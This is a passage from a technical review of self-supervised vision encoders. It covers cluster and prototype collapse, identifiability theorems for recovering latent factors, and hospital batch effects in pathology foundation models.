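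With ten clusters of 100 photographs, the dogs can fill one cluster and the cats the other nine. The number of clusters for each animal reflects how often people photographed it, so this split doesn't show that there are nine kinds of cat and one kind of dog. If the collection had 500 photographs of each animal, the same rule could give them five clusters each.

The nine cat clusters can be identical. In *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) found that many prototypes in these models converge to almost the same vector. If nine of the ten prototypes are copies of a single "cat" prototype, each cat image is assigned to each copy with probability 1/9. Each copy's average share is then 0.9/9 = 0.1, the same as the dog prototype's. All ten shares are equal, but there are only two distinct clusters. In the models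 that Govindarajan and colleagues examined, prototypes with more copies tended to receive more of the images.

Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, counted the distinct prototypes in published models, treating those within about 13° of each other as copies. DINO had 908 distinct prototypes out of 60,000. DINOv2 had 2,556 out of 131,072 for whole images, but 110,201 out of 131,072 for patches. CAPI, which learns its target prototypes separately from the encoder's main loss, had 16,383 out of 16,384. So the number of prototypes developers choose is a poor guide to how many groups the encoder forms, and even the number of distinct prototypes depends on the training procedure.

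### Training on unbalanced batches

To test the preference for clusters of equal size, Assran and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-1k and filled the batches in two ways. Balanced batches drew equally on 960 of the thousand classes. Unbalanced batches drew on eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Every photograph was equally likely to appear under both schemes, so only the grouping into batches changed. The team also tested MAE and data2vec, which have no term for spreading out the embeddings of a batch. Data2vec predicts the features of hidden parts of an image. The table shows how many percentage points each encoder gained or lost from unbalanced batches.

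| Method | ImageNet classes | Species of plants and animals | Counting objects | Distance to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −6.4 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

If a batch contains only two classes, grouping by class produces only two clusters, whereas grouping by pose or texture can spread the images evenly over many. Images generated from MSN's prototypes fit this explanation. The prototypes tended to correspond to ImageNet classes after balanced training, and to shapes, poses and textures after unbalanced training. Batches of two classes are far more extreme than ordinary data, so we can infer little about typical training runs from the size of the losses.

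In another experiment, an encoder dropped a property that was plainly visible in the images. Assran and colleagues put a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph in a small collection, with some digits much more common than others. When training favoured clusters of equal size, a photograph's nearest neighbours in feature space had different digits. When the researchers changed the training to favour cluster sizes that matched the digits' frequencies, the neighbours all had the same digit.

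They propose this replacement to handle unbalanced data. In their modified MSN, the loss pushes the prototypes' shares towards a power law, in which the share of the $k$-th prototype is proportional to $1/k^{\tau}$, with $\tau > 0$. They trained it on iNaturalist 2018, where some species are far more common than others. Accuracy at classifying species was 29.1% with equal shares, 30.1% with a power law and 32.1% with the true species frequencies.

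On ImageNet-1k, where the classes are roughly equal in size, the power law lowered accuracy on the same species from 41.9% to 22.0%. The remedy therefore works only if researchers already know roughly how common the categories are, and those who train without labels usually don't. The sizes of the resulting clusters also partly reflect what the researchers assumed.

### The same scans, different groups

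Objectives also differ in the scale of structure they favour. When Ivezić and colleagues trained DINOv3 and I-JEPA on the same medical images, I-JEPA did much better at detecting fatty liver and DINOv3 at classifying tissue. They also examined which parts of an image each encoder represented as similar.

In ultrasound images, cosine similarity to a point chosen inside the liver separated the liver from the rest of the image significantly better with I-JEPA features than with DINOv3 features. I-JEPA's attention covered whole organs, while DINOv3's tended to follow sharp boundaries, such as the edges of the kidney and diaphragm. Learning to predict one region from another may favour similar features across a large, continuous organ. Nearness may also contribute, because the liver is a single connected region and distance from the chosen point alone would separate it better than chance.

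On tissue slides, the advantage reversed. Two pathologists reviewed the visualisations without knowing which model had produced them, and found DINOv3's the easiest to interpret. Some of its attention heads consistently picked out cell nuclei, and others picked out dense chromatin. I-JEPA mostly captured coarse contrasts, such as tissue against empty glass.

A researcher who used only I-JEPA might conclude that organs are the natural units of these images, while one who used only DINOv3 might conclude that boundaries and cells are. Ivezić and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the training task, but acknowledge that the methods also differ in architecture and augmentations. They tested only small models, so larger ones might differ less.

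### A circular inference

Some arguments from clusters assume what they set out to prove. In its simplest form, the reasoning is:

1. Training treats A and B as alike.
2. The encoder gives A and B similar embeddings.
3. So A and B are alike in nature.

Successful training gives A and B similar embeddings whether or not they are alike in any other way. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the probability of similar embeddings is close to 1 in both cases, so observing them adds almost nothing to the reasons people already had for treating A and B as alike.

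Published arguments that mistake a training assumption for a finding are rarely obvious, because the assumption usually enters through a general rule about which images to treat as similar. Suppose an encoder trained with colour distortion places black and brown Labradors together, and a researcher concludes that coat colour matters little to what kind of dog an animal is. That may be true, but the encoder's developers assumed something like it when they chose the augmentation. Similarly, training that treats neighbouring patches of tissue as positive pairs is designed to give them similar embeddings, so that similarity is not a discovery about the tissue.

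For the most part, a training objective can only use regularities that are present in the images. If no two photographs had anything in common, training could still produce one cluster per photograph, but it would have no basis for grouping them into classes. The difference that Ben-Shaul and colleagues found between real and arbitrary classes also suggests that semantic clusters depend on something in the images.

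But images contain many regularities, and the objective affects which of them the encoder keeps. The handwritten digits were equally visible in both of Assran and colleagues' training runs, yet they determined the nearest neighbours in only one. Even the theorems on when training recovers the content shared by positive pairs take the choice of pairs as given. The regularity may also come from how people took the photographs, as with huskies in snow. In the cat and dog example, the nine-to-one split of clusters comes from the relative numbers of cat and dog photographs and the rule that clusters must be equal in size, not from the variety of the animals.

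### Testing where a cluster comes from

A researcher who finds nine clusters of cats can test whether they are more than a product of training by training another model on the same photographs with a different objective. MAE is a useful choice because it has no positive pairs and no term that favours equal clusters. If the same nine groups appear in its features, those parts of the original objective cannot explain them. Agreement between SimCLR and VICReg would be weaker evidence, since both rely on augmentations and may share a preference for clusters of equal size. K-means is a poor choice for finding the clusters because it could reintroduce that preference.

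Changing the augmentations used in training tests which groupings depend on them. If the black and brown Labradors separate after training without colour distortion, their grouping depended on it. Weng and colleagues removed augmentations one at a time from the view that their method, ReSA, uses to compute clusters during training, and every removal improved the clustering. Removing random crops improved it most but substantially reduced the accuracy of a linear probe, so better-defined clusters do not always mean more useful features.

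To test whether the number of clusters depends on how common each animal is, the researcher can change the proportions and train again. If the cats go from nine clusters to five when the collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, the original number mostly reflected how common cats were. For published models, the balance of the training data may depend on an earlier encoder. For example, the groups that DINOv2 had separated affected how often each kind of image appeared in DINOv3's training.

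The most informative test uses a property that played no part in training, such as the cats' ancestry, measured from their DNA. If the nine clusters match ancestry much better than random groups of the same sizes do, the rule about equal sizes cannot explain the match. The researcher would still have to rule out differences in how people photograph each breed. On t-SNE maps of several encoders, Weng and colleagues saw separate groups within the classes "bird" and "horse", although neither the objective nor the class labels distinguished those groups. Some of the bird groups separated cassowaries from ostriches, which are different species, but some of the horse groups separated whole horses from horses' heads, a difference in framing.

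## When training provably recovers the factors behind the images

A training objective can impose groups on photographs, but several theorems give conditions under which it also forces the features to match the quantities that produced the photographs. They assume that an unknown process $g$ produces each image from a list of latent factors $z$, such as an object's position, its size and the lighting. The encoder $f$ turns the image into features, so the map from factors to features is $h(z) = f(g(z))$. The factors are identifiable if every encoder that minimises the objective recovers them up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation.

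### Features that agree with each other

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often ran together. Features are statistically identifiable if any two encoders $f_1$ and $f_2$ that minimise the same objective on the same data agree, up to a simple transformation $T$. They are structurally identifiable if the features also agree with the factors $u$ that generated the images. Both definitions allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$:

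$$\|f_1 - T \circ f_2\| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|T \circ f - u\| \le \varepsilon$$

Training runs can all produce the same feature without recovering the factor behind the images, even up to a shift and rescaling. Suppose the images show a ball at position $p$, between 0 and 1, and every run produces the feature $p^3$. Moving the ball from 0 to 0.5 changes the feature by 0.125, but moving it from 0.5 to 1 changes it by 0.875, so no shift or rescaling turns the feature into the position. Every run could also produce the average brightness of the image, which might have nothing to do with the position.

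Even agreement between runs is only approximate in practice. Nelson and colleagues took two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and looked for the rotation, shift and rescaling that brought their features closest together. The remaining error averaged about 21% of the diameter of the feature space.

To get from the first property to the second, they add assumptions about how the images arise. For an autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly, they assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that the process $g$ roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black frame meets the distance condition, because a small step changes two thin strips of pixels of the same area wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the same step changes more of the image when the square is larger, because the strips are longer.

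Under these assumptions, independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent combinations of the features, nearly recovers the individual factors. On four collections of scenes with known factors, ICA raised the average score for how far each feature encodes a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65. On the only collection of real photographs, which show a robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

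### Why pairs of views help

Without assumptions about $g$, the images alone cannot identify the factors. Suppose the values of two factors form a round Gaussian cloud. Rotating each point around the centre by 180° times its distance from the centre mixes the factors in a spiral but leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, so no test of that distribution can detect the rotation.

Pairs of similar images can distinguish the unscrambled version from the scrambled one. The points (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) are 0.1 apart. The scrambling turns the first by 180° and the second by 198°, which puts them about 0.34 apart. If two such points often form a positive pair, an objective that pulls positive pairs together favours the unscrambled version.

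Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, turned this idea into a theorem about InfoNCE. They assume that the factors are spread uniformly over a sphere, that no two settings of the factors give the same image, and that the factors $\tilde z$ of an image's partner follow

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z \cdot \tilde z}$$

so that partners tend to be close on the sphere, and equally so in every direction. As the number of negatives grows, minimising InfoNCE becomes equivalent to matching this distribution with one of the form $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. If the encoder is flexible enough to match it exactly, $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)$ is proportional to $z \cdot \tilde z$ for every pair. A map that preserves all dot products up to a constant can only rotate, reflect and rescale the sphere, so the features are the true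 factors up to those changes.

In simulations with ten factors, linear regression from the features to the factors reached an $R^2$ of 99.4%, compared with 67.0% from the raw observations. The $R^2$ stayed above 98% for several other distributions of the factors or the pairs. But recovery got much worse once the factors were more tightly concentrated than the positive pairs, because an image's partner was then no closer to it than a random image. The theorem also requires a loss that fits the pairs, so a different kind of noise in the pairs can require a different measure of similarity.

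### Content and style

Augmentations don't usually change every factor. Colour jitter can turn a brown dog on a red sofa into a greenish dog on a purple sofa, but it doesn't change the dog's breed, pose or position. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call a factor "content" if augmentation never changes it and "style" if augmentation can change it. With colour jitter, the dog's breed is content and its coat colour is style. If cropping is also used, the dog's position in the frame becomes style too.

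Their theorem covers encoders that output as many numbers as there are content factors and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(f(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two views and $H$ is the entropy of the features, which is large when they spread evenly over their range. If a feature depended on style, it would differ between views, and the first term would be larger than it needs to be. If the features left out some of the content, they could not spread out as fully. The best encoder therefore outputs an invertible function of the content, and style has no influence of its own.

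The theorem doesn't require independent factors, which makes it more realistic than the others. But it guarantees less, because the invertible function can distort and mix the content factors in any smooth way. Position and pose might both be encoded in a form that no linear probe can recover.

Dependence between factors also makes probe results harder to interpret. In simulations, a non-linear probe predicted content almost perfectly from the learned features. It predicted style with an $R^2$ of only 0.07 when the factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. A probe can therefore predict colour from features that encode only the kind of object, as may have happened with the grey photographs.

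Ordinary augmentations do not divide the factors as neatly as the theorem assumes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven kinds of object under coloured spotlights. When they made the second view by re-rendering the scene with different hues, a linear probe classified the object correctly every time. When they instead applied colour distortion to the finished image, accuracy fell to 42% (chance is about 14%). Adding small random crops to the colour distortion restored it to 100%, but the features still predicted the object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.69, although cropping should have made position a style factor.

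### The LeJEPA theorem

Klindt and colleagues assume a world with $N$ independent factors, each following a standard Gaussian distribution. The factors $z'$ of the second view are

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a factor's values in the two views. The second view has the same overall distribution as the first. LeJEPA's objective becomes

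$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N)$$

The constraint is what the SIGReg term would enforce if it worked perfectly. Klindt and colleagues prove that the loss cannot fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and that it reaches this minimum only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

The proof depends on how much the noise weakens the correlation between views for different functions of a factor. Each feature has variance 1, so it contributes 2 minus twice this correlation to the loss. For the linear feature $z$, the correlation is $\rho$. For a quadratic feature, the average of $z'^2 - 1$ given $z$ is $\rho^2(z^2-1)$, so the correlation is $\rho^2$. The Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated functions of a Gaussian variable, and the first three after the constant are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. A Hermite polynomial of degree $d$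 has a correlation of $\rho^d$. For products of these polynomials in different factors, $d$ is the total degree.

Any feature with mean zero and variance 1 is a sum of such terms. If a share $w_d$ of its variance comes from degree $d$, its correlation between views is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \;\le\; \rho$$

with equality only if the feature is entirely linear. Every bit of curvature lowers the agreement between views. The constraint then keeps the features uncorrelated, so that they cannot all copy the same factor.

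The table works this out for $\rho = 0.9$.

| Feature | Correlation between views | Loss | Excess over a linear feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.810 | 0.380 | 0.180 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.542 | 0.342 |
| 80% of variance linear, 20% quadratic | 0.882 | 0.236 | 0.036 |

Klindt and colleagues prove that if the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, the non-linear part of their variance is at most $\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. Here, an excess loss of only 0.036 per dimension gives a bound of 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, so up to a fifth of the variance could be non-linear.

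The bound is hard to use on photographs because nobody knows $\rho$. A loss of 0.236 could come equally from the partly quadratic feature in the last row or from a perfectly linear feature with $\rho$ at 0.882.

### Only Gaussian factors

The converse theorem covers a wider class of worlds, in which the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the second view adds independent noise to some function of the first. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the best features with variance 1 and no correlations are always linear, the factors must be Gaussian. The most predictable feature of a factor either only rises or only falls as the factor increases, but it is linear only when the factor is Gaussian.

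Suppose a ball wanders at random between walls at 0 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere. The most predictable feature of its position $p$ is $\cos(\pi p)$ rather than $p$ itself, and this feature flattens out near the walls. A step from 0 to 0.25 changes it by 0.29, while a step from 0.25 to 0.5 changes it by 0.71. A linear probe on this feature would still predict $p$ with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. So a probe can score almost perfectly even when equal steps in position differ by more than a factor of two in the feature.

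This result assumes Gaussian factors, whereas classical ICA can separate linearly mixed factors only if at most one of them is Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues' structural identifiability result also requires non-Gaussian factors. Nobody can observe the factors behind photographs, so we can't directly check which assumption holds.

### How well recovery works

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated factors scrambled by a known process. With up to 2,048 factors, linear regression from the features recovered them with an $R^2$ above 0.999. With 4,096 factors, $R^2$ fell to 0.66, but a larger batch raised it back to 0.999. The encoder's structure matched the scrambling process, so these tests show that training can find the solution with a well-suited encoder, but not that a vision transformer would find it on photographs. Among the factor distributions they tried, recovery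 was best for Gaussians, as the converse predicts, though SIGReg still worked for a fairly wide range of shapes.

A more demanding test used pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles were Gaussian and the pairs followed the assumed noise, $R^2$ reached 0.95. Another version used pairs of frames from an arm that a trained controller was moving towards targets. In the best case, linear probes predicted the two angles with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles accounted for only 0.50 of the variance in the features. Most probing studies report only how well the features predict the factors, which can be fairly high even when a linear function of the factors explains only half of the variance in the features.

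For natural images, Klindt and colleagues could test only a consequence of the theorem, that linear probes should be able to read properties people have annotated. They used nine yes-or-no properties from ImageNet-X, a set of annotations for ImageNet photographs. Guessing would score 50%. LeJEPA averaged 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images and 65.6% for DINOv2, which had far more training data.

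The comparison somewhat favours LeJEPA, because the team used the 64 numbers its loss acts on but reduced the other encoders' features to 64 dimensions. Noisy annotations limit any probe's score, but 67.7% is still far below the near-perfect recovery in the simulations. The result is evidence that LeJEPA makes these properties relatively accessible, but it is little evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold for photographs.

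### The assumptions and real photographs

The assumption that the factors are independent is the easiest to reject. Huskies are photographed in snow more often than bassets are, so if breed and scenery are among the factors, they are correlated, and a theorem that requires independent factors doesn't apply. Redefining the factors could make them independent, but they might then no longer match properties that people have names for.

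Stationarity requires both views to have the same distribution, and whether this holds depends on the training method. SimCLR satisfies it because it makes both views by the same random procedure. DINO violates it when it compares small crops with large ones, since a small crop is more likely to show only part of an object, such as an animal's ear.

The LeJEPA theorem also needs every factor to have the same correlation between views, and augmentation is designed to prevent this. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.95 between views and lighting only 0.5. The square of position then has a correlation of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, well above that of lighting. An encoder with two features that only have to be uncorrelated with equal variance therefore does better by encoding position and its square than by encoding position and lighting.

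Nobody knows how many factors lie behind a collection of photographs, and the number probably isn't fixed, since a picture of two dogs has more factors than a picture of one. Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when an encoder has the wrong number of outputs, using data with eight true factors. An encoder with four outputs preserved about four dimensions of the factors and lost the rest. Extra outputs did little harm with one scrambling process, but with another, the spiral, they encoded non-linear functions of the factors.

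The image also has to determine the factors. A photograph of a dog from the front doesn't show its tail, and a tight crop removes most of the dog. In these cases no encoder can recover all the factors from the image.

The assumption about how the factors differ between views is the hardest to test. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check Zimmermann and colleagues' version of it without access to the true factors, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that the factors of natural images are inaccessible. Part of the difficulty is that different factors can describe the same scenes equally well, such as distance from the camera and the logarithm of that distance. If the logarithm is Gaussian and varies between views in the assumed way, LeJEPA recovers the logarithm, and a dog that goes from 1 metre away to 2 metres moves as far in feature space as one that goes from 10 metres to 20.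 The "true" factors in these theorems are whichever quantities satisfy the assumptions, which need not be the ones a physicist would choose.

### Weaker assumptions

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, drop the requirement that the factors be Gaussian. They study models that predict the features of the next observation from earlier ones, and assume only that the true factors equal some predictable value plus Gaussian noise of a fixed shape. The prediction can be arbitrarily non-linear. Because the noise has the same distribution around every predicted value, an encoder that stretched some regions more than others would make the noise larger in those regions. An encoder that keeps the noise distribution the same everywhere therefore recovers the factors up to a linear transformation and a shift.

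This doesn't contradict the converse theorem, which concerns an objective that compares two views directly, without a learned predictor. But the encoder must still give different features to all different images, so it cannot discard anything. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, September 2026), by the same researchers, allows each image to contain nuisance, meaning variation that doesn't help predict other images. The signal itself can change randomly from one view to the next, unlike content in the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. After training, a linear readout still recovers the signal, provided that the images preserve all the predictable information and training reaches the best possible value of the objective.

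The features may also encode nuisance factors. In one experiment with rendered objects, only the spotlight and the background were related across the two images. The most consistent of the four training methods recovered these factors with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, but its features also predicted one coordinate of the object's position, a nuisance factor, with an $R^2$ of 0.64. A probe can therefore decode a property that did not help in training, as with the rotations it could read from SimCLR's features.

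*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rotation that the LeJEPA theorem leaves undetermined. This rotation may mix factors such as position and lighting in each feature, and because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, no test of the features' distribution can find the original axes. DSReg instead uses the images to estimate which observed variables, such as pixels, change with each feature, and chooses the rotation with the fewest such dependencies. This recovers each factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of variables and their effects don't cancel out.

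Zheng and colleagues confirmed this on simulated and rendered data, where DSReg came close to the best rotation fitted with labels. The condition looks hard to meet for raw photographs. A dog can appear anywhere in the frame, so its position and its coat colour can each affect any pixel. Both factors then affect the same set of pixels, and the guarantee fails unless some other description of the image distinguishes them.

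### Consequences for probes and distances

The conclusions a researcher may draw depend on the transformation that a theorem leaves undetermined. The table applies only when all of the theorem's conditions hold exactly.

| Features match the factors up to | Proved by | A linear probe can read every factor | Distances match | Each feature is one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
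| Rotation or reflection (and overall scale) | Zimmermann and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues | Yes | Yes, up to scale | Not necessarily |
| Linear transformation and shift | Mikulasch and Zenke | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Any smooth invertible function, for content only | von Kügelgen and colleagues | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

All of these results concern the vectors used to compute the loss. In SimCLR, those are the projection head's outputs, not the encoder features that people use after training.

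A probe can be accurate even when training has not recovered the factors, as the examples of the robot arm and the ball between two walls show. To test for recovery, researchers need images with known factors, and they should predict both the factors from the features and the features from the factors.

Even where distances do match, they depend on the training images. The LeJEPA theorem gives every factor a variance of 1, so the unit of distance for each factor is its standard deviation in the training collection. If the standard deviation is 15 centimetres for a dog's height and 2 metres for its distance from the camera, a 15-centimetre difference in height counts as much as a 2-metre difference in distance. In a collection of only terriers, the same 15 centimetres would count for much more, because terriers vary less in height.

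## Features organised by hospital, scanner and batch

The identifiability theorems treat all the factors behind an image alike, including those of no interest to researchers. In medical images, some of the strongest factors come from how a laboratory made the picture. To diagnose cancer, pathologists study thin slices of tissue under a microscope, usually after staining them with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that hospitals differ in how they take the biopsy, prepare and cut the tissue, stain it and scan the slide. These differences, known as batch effects, carry no information about the patient's disease, but they are easy to see. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, patches from one hospital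 are markedly more purple than those from another.

An objective without labels does not train a network to discard a hospital's visual signature. Two crops of one slide always come from the same hospital, so both carry its signature. If the negatives come from other hospitals, a contrastive network can use a purple tint to distinguish them from the positive. A masked autoencoder needs the tint to predict the missing pixels. Colour distortion makes the tint less useful, but it doesn't hide the scanner's resolution or image compression.

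How much a hospital signature matters depends on whether a probe can decode the hospital from the embeddings, whether the hospital dominates distances between embeddings, and whether the signature makes a prediction worse. Some of these can be true when others are not.

### Decoding the hospital

Probes can nearly always decode which hospital a tissue image came from. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members took part in Kömen and colleagues' study, reports accuracies of 88–98% across 20 encoders trained on tissue images. The hospital can be identified even with DINOv2, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) used its Base version to classify Camelyon patches from two hospitals by a vote among each patch's nearest neighbours. This identified the correct hospital 91.2%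 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A high score here is not a fault in itself, since any encoder that preserves colour will preserve differences in staining.

### Counting neighbours

To test whether the hospital dominates distances, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index:

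$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i B_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$, by cosine distance, $B_i$ is the number that share its biological class and $C_i$ is the number that share its medical centre. Both sums run over every image in the collection, and the division comes last. Suppose a patch of breast cancer has these 50 nearest neighbours:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
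| Same cancer type | 20 | 8 |
| Other cancer type | 16 | 6 |

For this patch, 28 neighbours share the cancer type and 36 share the centre, which gives 28/36, or about 0.78.

De Jong and colleagues computed the index with $k = 50$ for ten pathology encoders. Their 2,000 patches came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and covered five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, while its predecessor, Phikon, scored 0.84.

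Random vectors would score about 1 here, because the cancer types have the same set of sizes as the centres (two with 500 patches, one with 400 and two with 300). Virchow2 was therefore the only encoder to score better than random vectors would, even though random vectors would be useless for recognising cancer. The index compares organisation by cancer type with organisation by centre, but doesn't measure how much there is of either.

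On t-SNE maps, the patches generally formed clearer groups by centre than by cancer type, and Phikon-v2's map separated the centres almost perfectly. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the neighbours in the full feature space support the same conclusion. Virchow2 was the only encoder in which cancer type influenced the neighbours more than centre did, yet a linear probe (logistic regression) identified the centre from its class token with 95.7% accuracy.

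De Jong and colleagues also traced classification errors to the neighbours that caused them. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied patches. If centres had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that nearest-neighbour voting got wrong for this reason. This is weaker evidence of the centres' influence, because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

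### The worst-placed patches

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Kömen and colleagues' benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and it uses a different index:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same class but another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another class but the same centre. The patch above would score 8/(8 + 16), or about 0.33. The new index improves on the old one by excluding the 20 neighbours that share both labels, since they cannot show whether class or centre brought them close. It runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with those from 2025. Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 encoders they tested. According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data and models that also learned from text did best.

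Grisi and colleagues point out that many patches have no neighbours of either counted type among their nearest $k$, and so drop out of the index. On Camelyon, only 10–46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder. Their replacement, published in July 2026, gives every patch a margin:

$$\mathrm{margin}(i) = \frac{d^{OS}(i) - d^{SO}(i)}{d^{OS}(i) + d^{SO}(i)}$$

Each distance is an average over the five nearest neighbours of that type, however far away they are. If a tumour patch is 0.3 from tumour patches at other hospitals and 0.2 from normal patches at its own, its margin is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means that hospital affects the distances around that patch more than biology does.

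The table gives results for six encoders on Camelyon. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour votes.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal (%) | Hospital (%) | PathoROB index | Median margin | Margins at or below 0 (%) | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9 | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5 | −0.20 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0 | −0.21 |
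| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2 | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3 | −0.66 |
| DINOv2, Base (photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5 | −0.18 |

Virchow2, UNI2-h, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L were all trained with DINOv2's method, so the objective alone does not determine how strongly the hospital affects the distances between embeddings. The amount of data does not determine it either, since the hospital dominates in Hibou-L even though it was trained on more than a million slides. Training on tissue can even strengthen this effect, because the hospital dominates far more in Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L than in the DINOv2 model trained on photographs.

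The average margin for the worst tenth of patches was negative for all 20 pathology encoders on all three patch collections. The sign alone is a weak test, because a patch that looked halfway between tumour and normal could have a slightly negative margin by chance even if hospitals had no effect. Differences in the size of the margin are more informative. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH's worst patches have considerably lower margins.

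Across the encoders, a nearest-neighbour vote identified the hospital more easily where the median margin was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Both measures are based on distances, so they were almost certain to agree, and the correlation does not show that decodability and dominance are the same. A linear probe can pick out a direction that contributes little to distance, so a feature can be decodable without being dominant.

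### When the signature harms a prediction

Predictions can be accurate even when the hospital signature is dominant. With Hibou-L, almost every patch has a negative margin, yet the vote distinguishes tumour from normal tissue 97.1% of the time. This may be because tumour and normal patches form separate groups within each hospital, so each patch gets its votes from the matching group at its own hospital. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the vote would work at a new hospital with no labelled patches.

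The danger is greatest when the hospital predicts the label in the training data. Researchers measure this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. If two hospitals supply the same number of patches, and 75% of one hospital's patches and 25% of the other's show tumours, V is 0.5. At V = 1, all the tumours come from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other.

Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes at increasing values of V and tested them on balanced data. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three collections. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.85 at hospitals absent from training. BIFOLD describes an example of such a failure, in which a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

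Whole-slide predictions suffer too. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) made these predictions by combining patch features from each of six encoders. Accuracy on balanced test slides fell as V rose in the training set, substantially for most combinations of encoder and dataset. CONCH and KEEP, which both learned from images and text, lost little accuracy on one set of breast cancer slides.

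These experiments deliberately create the association, so they show how severe the harm can get but not how often it occurs. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours, in which several encoders were robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. The harm depends on the data used to train the final classifier as well as on the encoder.

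### When hospital and disease go together

Subtracting each hospital's average embedding corrects for hospital differences if the hospitals have similar patients, but otherwise it also removes part of the disease signal. Suppose one feature is 10 for malignant tissue and 0 for benign tissue, and hospital A's stain adds 5 to every patch. Hospital A has 90 malignant patches out of 100, and hospital B has 10 out of 100. The averages are 14 and 1, so subtracting them removes a difference of 13, of which 5 comes from the stain and 8 from the difference in malignancy rates.

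| Patches | Number | Before | After subtracting the hospital's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, hospital A | 90 | 15 | 1 |
| Benign, hospital A | 10 | 5 | −9 |
| Malignant, hospital B | 10 | 10 | 9 |
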